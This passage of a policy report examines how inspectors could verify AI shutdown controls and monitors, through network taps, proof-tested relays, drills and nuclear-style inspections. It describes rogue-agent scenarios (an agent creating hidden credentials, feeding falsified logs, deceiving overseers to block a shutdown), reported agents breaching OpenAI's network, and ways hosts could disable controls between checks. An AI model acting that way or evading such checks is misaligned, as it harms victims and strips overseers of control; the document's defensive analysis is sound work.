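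A broken tap would send nothing, just like a working tap on an idle cable, so the tap should send a regular signal even when there is no traffic, like the "all OK" message in Johnston's Town Crier method. The host's equipment may release the fingerprints in batches to prevent leaks. If it does so once a minute, the inspector can date the last traffic only to within a minute.

Stopping one model while others keep running is harder to confirm, because the cable still carries the other models' traffic. The inspector would have to sample the traffic recorded after the order and check that none of the sample came from the banned model. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 answers would show that the model produced no more than about 0.1% of the remaining traffic. At a busy site, that could still be thousands of answers a day.

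Even if no data crosses the cable, that does not prove that the model has stopped computing. The inspector could combine the cable record with a power reading, or use what Cankaya calls memory wiping, which means filling the machines completely with random data and then requesting pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the machines return the correct data fast enough, they must be storing it themselves, which leaves no room for a model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of servers and hours for their disks. The federal bill would require the company to preserve the weights, so the company would first have to move a copy into sealed storage. The published experiments are at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

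Whether inspectors can confirm that a monitor ran depends on what the company has to record. Suppose the approved monitor would block one request in 10,000. For the other 9,999, the model gives the same answer whether the monitor is on or off, so re-running the model on those requests can't show whether the monitor was on. A sample of 3,000 requests has only a 26% chance of including one that the monitor should have blocked. If the company had to send the monitor's score with every answer across the tapped cable, inspectors could use each sampled record to check the monitor as well. The company would then find it hard to leave the monitor off for long without being caught.

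The same approach does not work for a stop module. The module may send nothing across the boundary until somebody orders a stop, so the record would look the same if an engineer had deleted the module.

The record could also help investigators after an incident, such as the long-unnoticed attacks by AI agents that California's governor described. If such an agent ran on monitored servers, the record would include its traffic from the first day, and the developer could not secretly edit it. Investigators could also re-examine old records with better software, which might expose a company that had fooled earlier checks.

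When the draft circulated online, a reader objected that a state could build a data centre without the inspector's knowledge, so the system would also need a reliable way to track chips. The author agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of the design as more political than technical. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap in coverage.

### How soon such a system could work

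*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes network taps in a scheme of six verification layers. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, with taps in one and sensors that measure things like power use in the other. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to detect violations by itself, so a cheat would have to get past all of them.

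The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. They are well suited to detecting secret training projects, which involve many potential witnesses. For example, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4. These layers may be less effective at detecting a disconnected shutdown mechanism, since one engineer could disconnect it alone.

| Source | Readiness and time | Cost |
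|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Can in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts; deployment should take weeks or months | Should be under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Layers that rely on people could start soon; a cheat could probably evade the technical ones until research advances | $120 billion to replace 4 million chips if their security features proved inadequate |
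| Harack and colleagues | Separate devices in perhaps several months; rules for data centres verifiable after five years of serious effort | Unknown for the network approach |

These estimates conflict less than they seem. Cankaya's figures are requirements that a good system should meet, not forecasts. The several months in Harack and colleagues' estimate would cover designing, building and deploying the devices, while the five years would cover a complete system. That system includes a neutral data centre, which both sides would build and guard, where the checks would run. Cankaya puts the checking room inside the host's site, which avoids moving secret data but adds a room to guard at every site.

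Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) estimates that the upfront cost of taps on a data centre's outside connections would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Most of the expense of monitoring would probably come from guards, inspections, the checking room and measures against hidden signals. The estimate assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the expected traffic between the models and their users, but Cankaya lists the real make-up of data centre traffic as an open question.

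The two schemes differ on how much a tap on the outside connections can reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such taps see only a small part of what the chips exchange, and might serve better as a supplement to re-running than as independent proof. Cankaya replies, in effect, that the outside connections carry the questions and answers, which reveal more about how a model is used than the numbers passing between chips. This argument is convincing for a model that serves users but less so for training, which can run for long periods with little visible on the outside connections.

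Harack and colleagues are more cautious about verifying emergency agreements than routine rules. They judge that states could not today verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and answer only "maybe" for five years from now. A shutdown order would probably come in such an emergency, so their five-year estimate for data-centre rules may be too optimistic for verifying shutdown mechanisms.

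Researchers have tested parts of Cankaya's design separately. A team at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tap could work if neither side trusted the other's processors. Cankaya says hostile experts still need to test that arrangement, and basic questions remain, such as how to install the taps securely and power them.

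### False alarms and plausible deniability

Cankaya's system is meant to deter a host that wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a host has reason to behave if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a company could earn $5 million by secretly running a banned model for a day, and the fine was $20 million, the daily maximum under the federal bill. A detection chance of just over 25% would make cheating unprofitable on average. This reasoning fails for a host that no longer cares about being caught, like North Korea in 2002. It also assumes that detection leads to punishment, which is not certain.

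When a check fails, the inspector may not know why. If the host cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match its fingerprint, Cankaya counts that as a failure by the host. But if a re-run gives a different answer from the one on record, the host may have lied about the model, or the equipment may have made a mistake. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays, which occasionally flip a bit in memory. If the computers in the checking room disagree with each other, no result comes out.

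If accidental faults spoil one check in 100,000, an inspector whose equipment makes 10,000 checks a day will see about 36 false alarms a year. A company that fails a check because it cheated can then claim that the failure was another accidental fault. Cankaya warns that such plausible deniability weakens deterrence, but that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a deliberate violation. In a domestic system, deniability could be worth money to a company, because the federal bill allows a grace period for technical defects.

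The inspector could abuse errors too. Its computer could leak one bit of secret information by deliberately causing a disagreement in the checking room, since the host cannot hide that no result came out. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate. The draft also calls for trials to learn which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed series of steps that ends by attributing each problem to error or malice, but it leaves those steps for others to define.

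*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a series of steps that could fill the gap. The inspector would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by checking a larger sample. If that did not resolve the concern, the inspector could demand more intrusive access, such as a look at the code. In an extreme case, the inspector could ask the host to turn off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Partial penalties could also discourage a host from hiding one large violation among many small, ambiguous ones.

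A larger sample should often show whether a mismatch was an accident. A random fault is unlikely to recur in the same place, whereas a company that has replaced its model or switched off its monitor will keep producing mismatches. Turning off the chips is harder if the fault concerns the shutdown mechanism, because the inspector would be asking the host to use the control that is in doubt. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on a separate way to stop the chips, such as cutting their power while the inspector watches.

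## Testing a shutdown by carrying it out

A power relay can fail to open even if its seal is unbroken and a signed report shows that its controller is running the approved software. Its contacts may have stuck together since it was last used. The seal and the report would both be accurate, since nobody has altered anything, so an inspector could find the fault only by testing the relay.

Industrial engineers have the same problem. Refineries and chemical plants use standardised emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous, as Feldgoise and colleagues note. These systems are almost always idle, so a fault can stay hidden until they are needed. Engineers therefore operate them at regular intervals, a practice called proof testing.

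### How often to test

A standard approximation gives the average chance that a dormant device will fail when somebody needs it:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Here λ (lambda) is the rate at which the device fails, and T is the time between tests. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λT. Since the fault could happen at any point in that period, the device will have been broken for half the period, on average, when the next test finds it.

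If a relay fails once every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 a year.

| Time between tests | Chance that the relay fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| Three months | 1.3% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One week | 0.1% |

The approximation works only while λT is small. It also assumes that each test finds every fault and that somebody repairs the fault at once. If each repair took the full 30 days that the federal bill allows without penalty, the relay would be out of action for another 0.8% of the time, twice the downtime that hidden faults cause under monthly testing. A company that already tests monthly would therefore gain more from quicker repairs than from weekly tests. Frequent testing can also cause faults, for instance if a technician forgets to reconnect the relay after a test.

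A failure rate of 0.1 a year may be reasonable for a relay, but it is probably too low for software that engineers change every week. If updates broke a software switch twice a year, monthly tests would leave about an 8% chance that the switch was broken when needed. It would be better to test such a switch after every update than on a fixed schedule.

The formula covers random faults, not deliberate disabling, because a company that knows the test dates can reconnect its switch in time. A company that keeps the switch disconnected for 10% of the year could pass all twelve tests if the dates were announced. Twelve tests on random days would have a 72% chance of finding the switch disconnected at least once, provided the company had no time to reconnect it after learning of a test.

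### What could go wrong when officials cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. It identifies five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

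The main example is an imaginary mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials that nobody has a full list of, and feeds the firm falsified logs. The model's developer can't stop the agent. The developer never had a shutdown switch that someone could disable, because the licence, for ordinary commercial reasons, gave it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

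Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power supply as the last resort. Their paper diagnoses weaknesses and proposes no tests, but each weakness suggests something a drill could include.

| Response | Why it might fail, according to Colgan and colleagues | What a drill could include |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | A simulated rogue agent that the staff on duty do not know about |
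| Revoking credentials | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about | Extra credentials planted in advance, to see whether staff find them |
| Shutdown by the developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | Test accounts on every cloud, and at least one licensed private copy |
| Shutdown by the data centre | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | A call at three in the morning |
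| Forced network disconnection | Officials have to reach many private companies, and one missed route is enough | A timed attempt to list and contact every network carrier at one site |
| Disconnection from the grid | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Cutting the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply |

These failures can also happen together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system might try to cause all of them, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. Separate drills that each start with accurate logs and a working telephone would not test for this. At least some drills should therefore begin with one of the usual tools already disabled.

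Finding the agent may be the slowest step. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice. An inspector could give a cloud company only what a victim would have, such as an internet address from which the agent attacked, and time how long the company takes to find the servers. The inspector could then compare that time with how long an agent would need to set itself up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can do so before officials find it and issue an order.

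Backup power is easier to test, and there is plenty of evidence that it does its job. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the best-known cluster of data centres in the United States, has had several episodes of this kind:

- In February 2025, a fault on a high-voltage line made data centres switch automatically to backup power, according to PJ Media's *Another AI Nightmare for the Electrical Grid* (2026).
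- That summer, a fire at a substation left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environment agency.
- When a line failed outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts, as much as three large power stations produce, left the grid in about 30 seconds, according to a newsletter from the design company ZURB.

An official who cut only the grid supply would therefore test whether the generators start. To test the shutdown, the inspector would have to see the batteries, generators and grid supply all disconnected from the same racks, and then see those racks lose power. Some sites will rely little on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply.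 A small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and ran on diesel generators instead.

An abrupt power test could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. The 3.1-gigawatt drop made lights flicker from Virginia to Chicago, and according to ZURB, the grid needs 11 minutes to settle. 404 Media, apparently describing the same event, reported flickering in homes across a similar area. A software shutdown could have a milder effect of the same kind, because chips draw much less power when they stop computing. An inspector should test the power cut on a few racks at a time, and warn the grid operator before any drill that stops a whole site.

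The legal delays are the hardest part to rehearse. If a company refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They describe the legal powers for forcing a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. The US government often uses its emergency powers over electricity. By July 2026, the Energy Department had issued six emergency orders since May for PJM, the grid operator that serves Virginia (Spotlight PA, 2026). But such orders let a grid operator switch data centres to their own generators, which relieves the grid and leaves the computers running.

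Officials could still hold an exercise on paper, in which they draft the court application, find out which judge is available at a weekend and time each step up to filing. The exercise would not show whether the judge would grant the order or how long an appeal would take. The federal bill would shorten this route by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown directly, with an audit afterwards, but a company that defied the order would presumably still end up in court. The European Commission already has a more direct power, which since 2 August has let it require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. Withdrawal would not necessarily stop a copy running outside the EU.

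Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The criticism applies to the federal bill, which names the official who gives the order but does not require anyone to rehearse carrying it out.

### What companies do now

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a company's own procedure, which it rewrote after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine a model's activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes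 that the alert is false.

An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors first flagged it, even if everyone met their targets. That is quick by the standards of most organisations, but agents can do a great deal in an hour. The rule sensibly requires the teams to pause if they are unsure.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI would have passed a test that checked only whether the tool raised an alert. Under the new rule, the same alert should lead to a pause if it receives the highest priority, since the responders had confirmed the activity was real.

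The decision to restart was also a weak point. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by early on 8 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The company didn't begin stopping the runs responsible until 19 July. A drill should therefore continue until someone approves a restart, and the inspector should ask what evidence that person used.

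The new monitoring covers training runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For OpenAI's more advanced Astra models, it covers all tool use. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to cut it back. An inspector should pick runs for a drill from every category the rule covers, and should also ask what happens in the categories it leaves out.

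In August, OpenAI was still building several tools to speed up shutdowns. One would let responders halt evaluations company-wide by type of task or agent. Another would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page within a short time. It would be easy to test the second tool by sending a page and telling everyone to ignore it. The company was also adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. This amounts to proof testing, but the company would be checking its own controls. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company eventually wants a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This would remove the half-hour of deliberation, but a false alarm could then stop legitimate work before anyone had checked the alarm.

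These are targets and plans, and OpenAI did not report a shutdown drill in either of its two statements, or say how many minutes any run took to stop. It paused a large class of research work immediately after the incident and later stopped some training for two weeks, so it can clearly halt work on a large scale when it wants to, but an outsider can't tell how fast. According to Constantin, when two members of Congress pressed the company about the incident, it replied on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown, but did not hand over the logs.

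The Fable 5 shutdown was a real event rather than a drill, but it provides more useful timing data than either statement. Nearly nine hours passed between the government's first demand and the moment one customer lost access, and no public record shows how much of that time went to deciding and how much to switching off. An inspector could get much better figures from a drill by recording when the problem began, when an alert reached a person, when somebody decided to act, when they sent the command, and when the last copy stopped responding. If the decision takes four hours and the command takes one minute, the company needs to clarify who can order a shutdown, because a faster switch would save at most a minute.

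### Announced, unannounced and partial drills

A drill can stop the whole service or only part of it, and the company may or may not know that it is coming.

| Drill | Cost | Disruption to users | How easily the company could stage a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service, announced | High, with lost business and staff on standby at every cloud | Severe, but customers can prepare | Easily, by repairing or reconnecting the mechanism beforehand |
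| Whole service, unannounced | Highest | Severe, and customers have no warning | With difficulty, if nobody who could reconnect it is warned |
| Part of the service, announced | Low | Slight, if other servers take over | Very easily, because only the chosen servers need to be in order |
| Part of the service, unannounced | Low | Slight | With difficulty on the servers the inspector picks, more easily elsewhere |

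Shutting down the whole service often would be hard to justify. A one-hour shutdown every month would take a service offline for 12 hours a year, enough to break a promise of 99.9% availability. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. An announced drill would at least let them test that plan.

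Partial drills disrupt service much less. If a model runs on 50 groups of servers, stopping one group for an hour removes 2% of the capacity, and most users might never notice. The inspector could do this every month, choosing the group at random. But if a company had bypassed the mechanism on a single group, testing three random groups each month would have only about an even chance of finding it within a year. A partial drill also doesn't show whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all respond to a shutdown call on the same evening.

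The two kinds of drill therefore work best together. Suppose a partial drill can reveal 70% of the possible faults, while the rest appear only when the whole service stops. With the failure rate of 0.1 a year used earlier, monthly partial drills and one full drill a year would reduce the chance of failure from 5% to about 1.8%. That is worse than the 0.4% from a full shutdown every month, but users would lose one hour a year instead of 12. The company could reduce the disruption further by running the full drill on a model it was about to retire. This would test every cloud route, although not necessarily the software that serves its newest model.

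It is difficult to surprise a company with a shutdown drill when an engineer can reconnect a software switch in seconds. If the inspector has to telephone the company to ask for a drill, the call may be enough warning. The inspector could instead hold a key that triggers the real shutdown command on a randomly chosen group of servers. Limiting the key to one small group at a time would reduce the damage if somebody stole it. The command should take the same path as a genuine order, because if drills were labeled, the company's software could be written to shut down only during drills.

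Some drills should start with simulated bad behaviour and leave the company to notice it, because a monitor can be in place and still miss what it is meant to catch. METR, an outside group, has already tried something close to this. It spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, according to Axios. Three weeks of expert work costs far more than stopping a group of servers for an hour, so a company could not do it every month. But the model does not resist in an ordinary drill, and a team of human attackers is the nearest safe substitute for a model that does.

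## How far the nuclear methods carry over to AI

Anthropic let METR spend three weeks attacking its monitors because it wanted to know what METR would find. Nuclear inspectors have often dealt with hosts who did not want anything found. The nuclear methods and those proposed for AI differ in what they can establish and in how much resistance from a host they can overcome.

| Method | Claims it supports | Whom it can catch | What else the inspector may learn | Use so far |
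|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Integrity | Careless staff; much less often a host that practises | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands a year at nuclear sites |
| Cameras and access logs | Integrity of physical controls | Insiders, and companies that want to stay within the law | Faces, screens and the layout of the site | More than 1,500 cameras at nuclear sites |
| Gate monitoring | Coverage, for objects too big to hide | A state | The number and size of shipments | 13 years at Votkinsk |
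| Measurement behind an information barrier | Presence of a warhead or its material | A state, if both sides trust the device | Only a yes or no, if the barrier works | Demonstrations and exercises |
| Remote attestation | Integrity of the software it measures | Careless engineers and remote intruders; less often the chip's owner | Which software versions the host runs | Commercial clouds, to protect customers' data |
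| Operating licences | Function, because the chip stops by default | A host that ignores orders but cannot alter the chip | Which chips the host has | No complete system |
| Network taps with re-running | Function, and coverage of the tapped servers | A state, if guards can rule out a second cable | When traffic rises and falls | Tests of separate parts |
| Shutdown drills | Function, and coverage of the routes in the drill | Careless companies; deceptive ones only by surprise | Reaction times and weak points | Routine for emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants |
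| Interviews and whistleblowers | All four, if somebody talks | A host that needs many accomplices | Whatever the person knows | Long-standing practice in other fields |

Seals, cameras and gate monitoring have the longest track records, and they all suit objects that stay in place or leave by lorry. Checking that no site or route has been missed has the weakest support, because gate monitoring, network taps and shutdown drills work only at sites and on routes that the inspector knows about.

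*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that private companies control most of it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. For shutdown mechanisms, the comparison fails most seriously because AI software can be copied.

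### A working switch and a copy somewhere else

If inspectors have measured the uranium in a sealed cask and the seal is still intact, they know that nobody is using that uranium elsewhere. They cannot reason this way about model weights, because somebody can copy the weights and an inspector would find nothing missing. Even if the power relay on the inspected racks works, it controls only the copy in that building.

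Copying is also quick. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. At an assumed network speed of 10 gigabits a second, sending them to another site would take about 13 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that border guards can detect, so even the machines needed to run a copy are harder to intercept.

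Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a state that had deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it. Ordinary training puts the weights on many chips at once, and engineers save snapshots along the way. Even tamper-proof training logs would not prove that no copies exist, because somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider.

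The copy still needs chips to run on, which gives the inspector another chance to find it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that secret research by AI systems would usually require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Unfortunately, according to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few.

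Counting chips can therefore limit the number of hidden copies but not rule them out. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy needs 16 chips and that an inspector's count for a whole country could be off by 1,000 chips. Up to 62 copies could be running undetected. That would be far too few to serve millions of customers, but one copy could be enough to keep a rogue agent running.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. If this worked, an intact switch would again control the only copy. This approach suits an unreleased model, like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It is much harder to apply to a commercial model such as Fable 5, which customers could reach through three other companies' clouds.

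Barnett's preferred answer is not to train dangerous models, but that does not help an official who has to stop one already running. A shutdown switch can still be useful even though models can be copied. OpenAI's own testers were running the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so a working switch would probably have ended the attack if somebody had used it in time.

### Changes that leave no trace

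Nuclear cheating often leaves physical evidence. Centrifuges scatter distinctive particles when they enrich uranium to weapons grade. Baker reports that when the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran, it found uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. At an AI data centre, inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). If a host disabled a stop control last week and restored it yesterday, an inspector testing it today would find it working. The only evidence would be a record that some device made at the time.

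The IAEA owns its seals and cameras, but an AI inspector would have to rely heavily on records from the company's own servers, because the shutdown control runs on them. The inspector's own power meter or network tap could not show whether the shutdown software was intact the day before.

AI equipment also changes faster than inspectors have managed to agree on inspection methods. Britain and Norway began work on their information barrier in 2007 and still called it a research tool in 2015. If a company replaces its chips every five years (an assumption), a chip that was new at the start of a project that long would be replaced before the end. Inspection procedures would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

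Hiring inspectors would also be difficult because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

These problems are less serious for the physical parts of a shutdown mechanism. A relay works much the same way whatever chips are in the racks, and an inspectorate could send an electrician to check it. Rapid replacement of chips even helps, because a government that wants better controls in them can require those controls in the next generation, whereas a nuclear plant may run for decades with the equipment it has.

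### Baker's case: states have solved problems this hard before

Baker studied nuclear verification to compare the obstacles to an AI treaty with those that states had already overcome, and concluded that, with preparation, most would be no worse. Governments might refuse to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Governments might also fear having inspectors near secret equipment. New START addressed a similar concern by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the technical details.

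Cost is the other likely objection. Baker imagined a world with 2.5 billion AI chips and calculated that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 of them a year for a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA already checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year.

The argument depends on researchers first developing secure, affordable and privacy-protecting ways to check chips, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could easily strengthen later. The IAEA's system grew this way, starting with research reactors and expanding to all the nuclear sites that a state declared. The agency gained much stronger powers to look for secret sites only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. Improvements that the agency could adopt by majority vote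 came years sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify.

Shutdown checks could likewise start small, such as with a monthly test of one relay, and become much better over time if the law let officials add to them. Under the federal bill, adding inspections that take place before an emergency order might require another act of Congress.

Few states have tried to cheat the strongest verification systems, so the nuclear record is less reassuring than it looks. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. Inspections may have deterred cheating, or states that wanted to cheat may have preferred to build secret sites, as Iraq did. An AI company or government could also choose to cheat at a secret site instead of an inspected one.

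Baker's claim was about training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. The cost estimate assumes that a cheat needs at least 10,000 chips, so a fairly small sample will probably include one of them, but disabling a shutdown mechanism may require altering only one control. Baker acknowledged that nuclear arms control offers no obvious analogue to verifying software, and most shutdown controls are software. Baker and four co-authors also acknowledged in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the first of Baker's preparations is unfinished.

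### Daley's case: solving one problem makes another worse

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would reassure both sides, but they would also give each side a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

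In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the national-security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that AI verification could get stuck in a similar way. A host that fears spying restricts what the inspector can see, which leaves the inspector less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the host's fear of spying.

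Better technology does not necessarily help, because an AI system that can detect a violation in routine records might also infer from them how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. The host also has to consider what a future AI system could infer from the records the inspector keeps.

The argument builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also uses. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether the host was complying, but real inspections reveal more, especially where permitted and forbidden work look alike and share a building. A missile silo is easy to identify, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two. *The Manhattan Trap* is more pessimistic, concluding that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to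 succeed.

The same thing could happen with a stop control. An inspector might ask for a status report every minute. The company might object that the reports would reveal when it restarts its servers to test new models, and offer a daily summary instead. A senator might then point out that a daily summary could miss an hour when the control was off, leading the inspector to ask for the complete server logs, which would reveal far more than the original reports.

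A power relay largely avoids this problem, because a crude meter reveals little beyond the loss of power. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from the host's secrets and the host can check what the inspector collected. Tests of AI monitors and the results of shutdown drills are much harder to filter. A thorough drill produces a list of the ways a shutdown could fail, which would be as useful to a saboteur as to a regulator.

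National regulators have an advantage over rival states because a company must accept inspections that the law requires. But the company can still lobby against the law. In the debate over the nuclear test ban, opponents knew that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal. They assumed the best possible conditions for cheating and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Opponents of a shutdown law could use Johnston's results on seals in the same way.

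Legislators could make it harder to disable a stop control undetected by limiting how long one can be out of action before inspectors must detect it. A one-hour limit would require constant automatic monitoring, while regular visits might be enough for a one-month limit. The choice is political as well as technical, because it depends on how much risk the public will accept and how much monitoring the companies will tolerate. Neither California's order nor the federal bill sets such a limit.

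### Whether inspectors in the building are enough

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for cheat-proof devices, because the United States and China could place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around, question employees and have read-only access to the companies' messages, code and computing records. According to the commentary, companies already keep such records, and most log employees' screens and keystrokes. The commentary also argues that a company could hardly hide a forbidden training run from these inspectors.

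The commentary also plays down the risk to trade secrets, arguing that they already leak through spies and employees who change jobs. This is a fair challenge to proposals that require years of research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is similarly hopeful about some simpler checks, and lists properties that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, how it uses that power and whether it follows its own safety procedures.

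There is a strong case that the nuclear methods carry over to limits on AI development. A large training run needs thousands of chips and many people over a long period, so an inspector who misses it at first may still find it days later. If doubts remain, the host can unplug the chips. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could confirm the chips are unplugged with cameras or a visit, and perhaps from the site's power use alone. Barnett treats unplugging as a last resort, because the host would also lose the benefits of its existing models.

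AI Frontiers adds that inspectors could ensure that kill switches work quickly, but does not explain how. This is harder for a system that has to keep running. If a group of hospitals uses a model to sort emergency calls, an inspector cannot resolve doubts by unplugging it, because the hospitals need it on. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training look for activity that should not be happening, but to check a stop control they need to know what would happen if somebody gave the order. They cannot learn that by reading work records or walking around the building.

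They could learn it from a drill if the hospitals had a backup, such as an earlier version of the model, to take the calls while the inspector stopped the current one. But Barnett expects that restraint will mean giving up more as society comes to depend on AI, and drills will probably become harder to arrange for the same reason.

Between drills, the inspectors would depend mainly on the company's own records, which the company could alter to deceive them. The best reply on behalf of AI Frontiers is that the company would need accomplices, whom inspectors could question, but disabling a stop control may take only one engineer.

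Inspections could expose national security secrets as well as trade secrets. If Chinese inspectors could read the shutdown code for an American model, their government might learn how to switch off systems that American hospitals and power companies rely on. The American government might therefore let them see training records but not shutdown code. A domestic regulator would pose much less of a risk, so placing inspectors inside companies is more promising under national law than under a treaty.

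### Three days without a stop control

The value of visits depends on how long a violation lasts. Suppose that inspectors visit a data centre 12 times a year, unannounced and at random, and test its stop control every time. The host disables the control for three days and then restores it. (All the figures in this example are assumptions, including the ones for added safeguards.) On average, 12 × 3/365, or about 0.1, visits will fall within the three days. The chance of at least one is:

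P = 1 − e^(−12×3/365) ≈ 9%

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula applies when a visit is equally likely at any moment, however recent the last one was. If the inspectors came exactly once each calendar month, the host could disable the control from the end of a visit until the end of that month without risking an inspection. But truly random visits can leave long gaps. The chance of no visit in a given 60-day period is about one in seven.

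| Random visits a year | Chance of a visit while the control is off for three days | Chance of a visit while it is off for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 28 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 84 | 50% | 1% |
| 280 | 90% | 3% |

Nuclear treaties offer no precedent for the inspection rates in the lower rows of the table. According to Baker, American and Soviet or Russian inspectors had annual quotas of between 10 and 28 inspections, which had to cover many sites. If a data centre needed 280 visits a year, it would make as much sense for inspectors to live there, as they did at Votkinsk.

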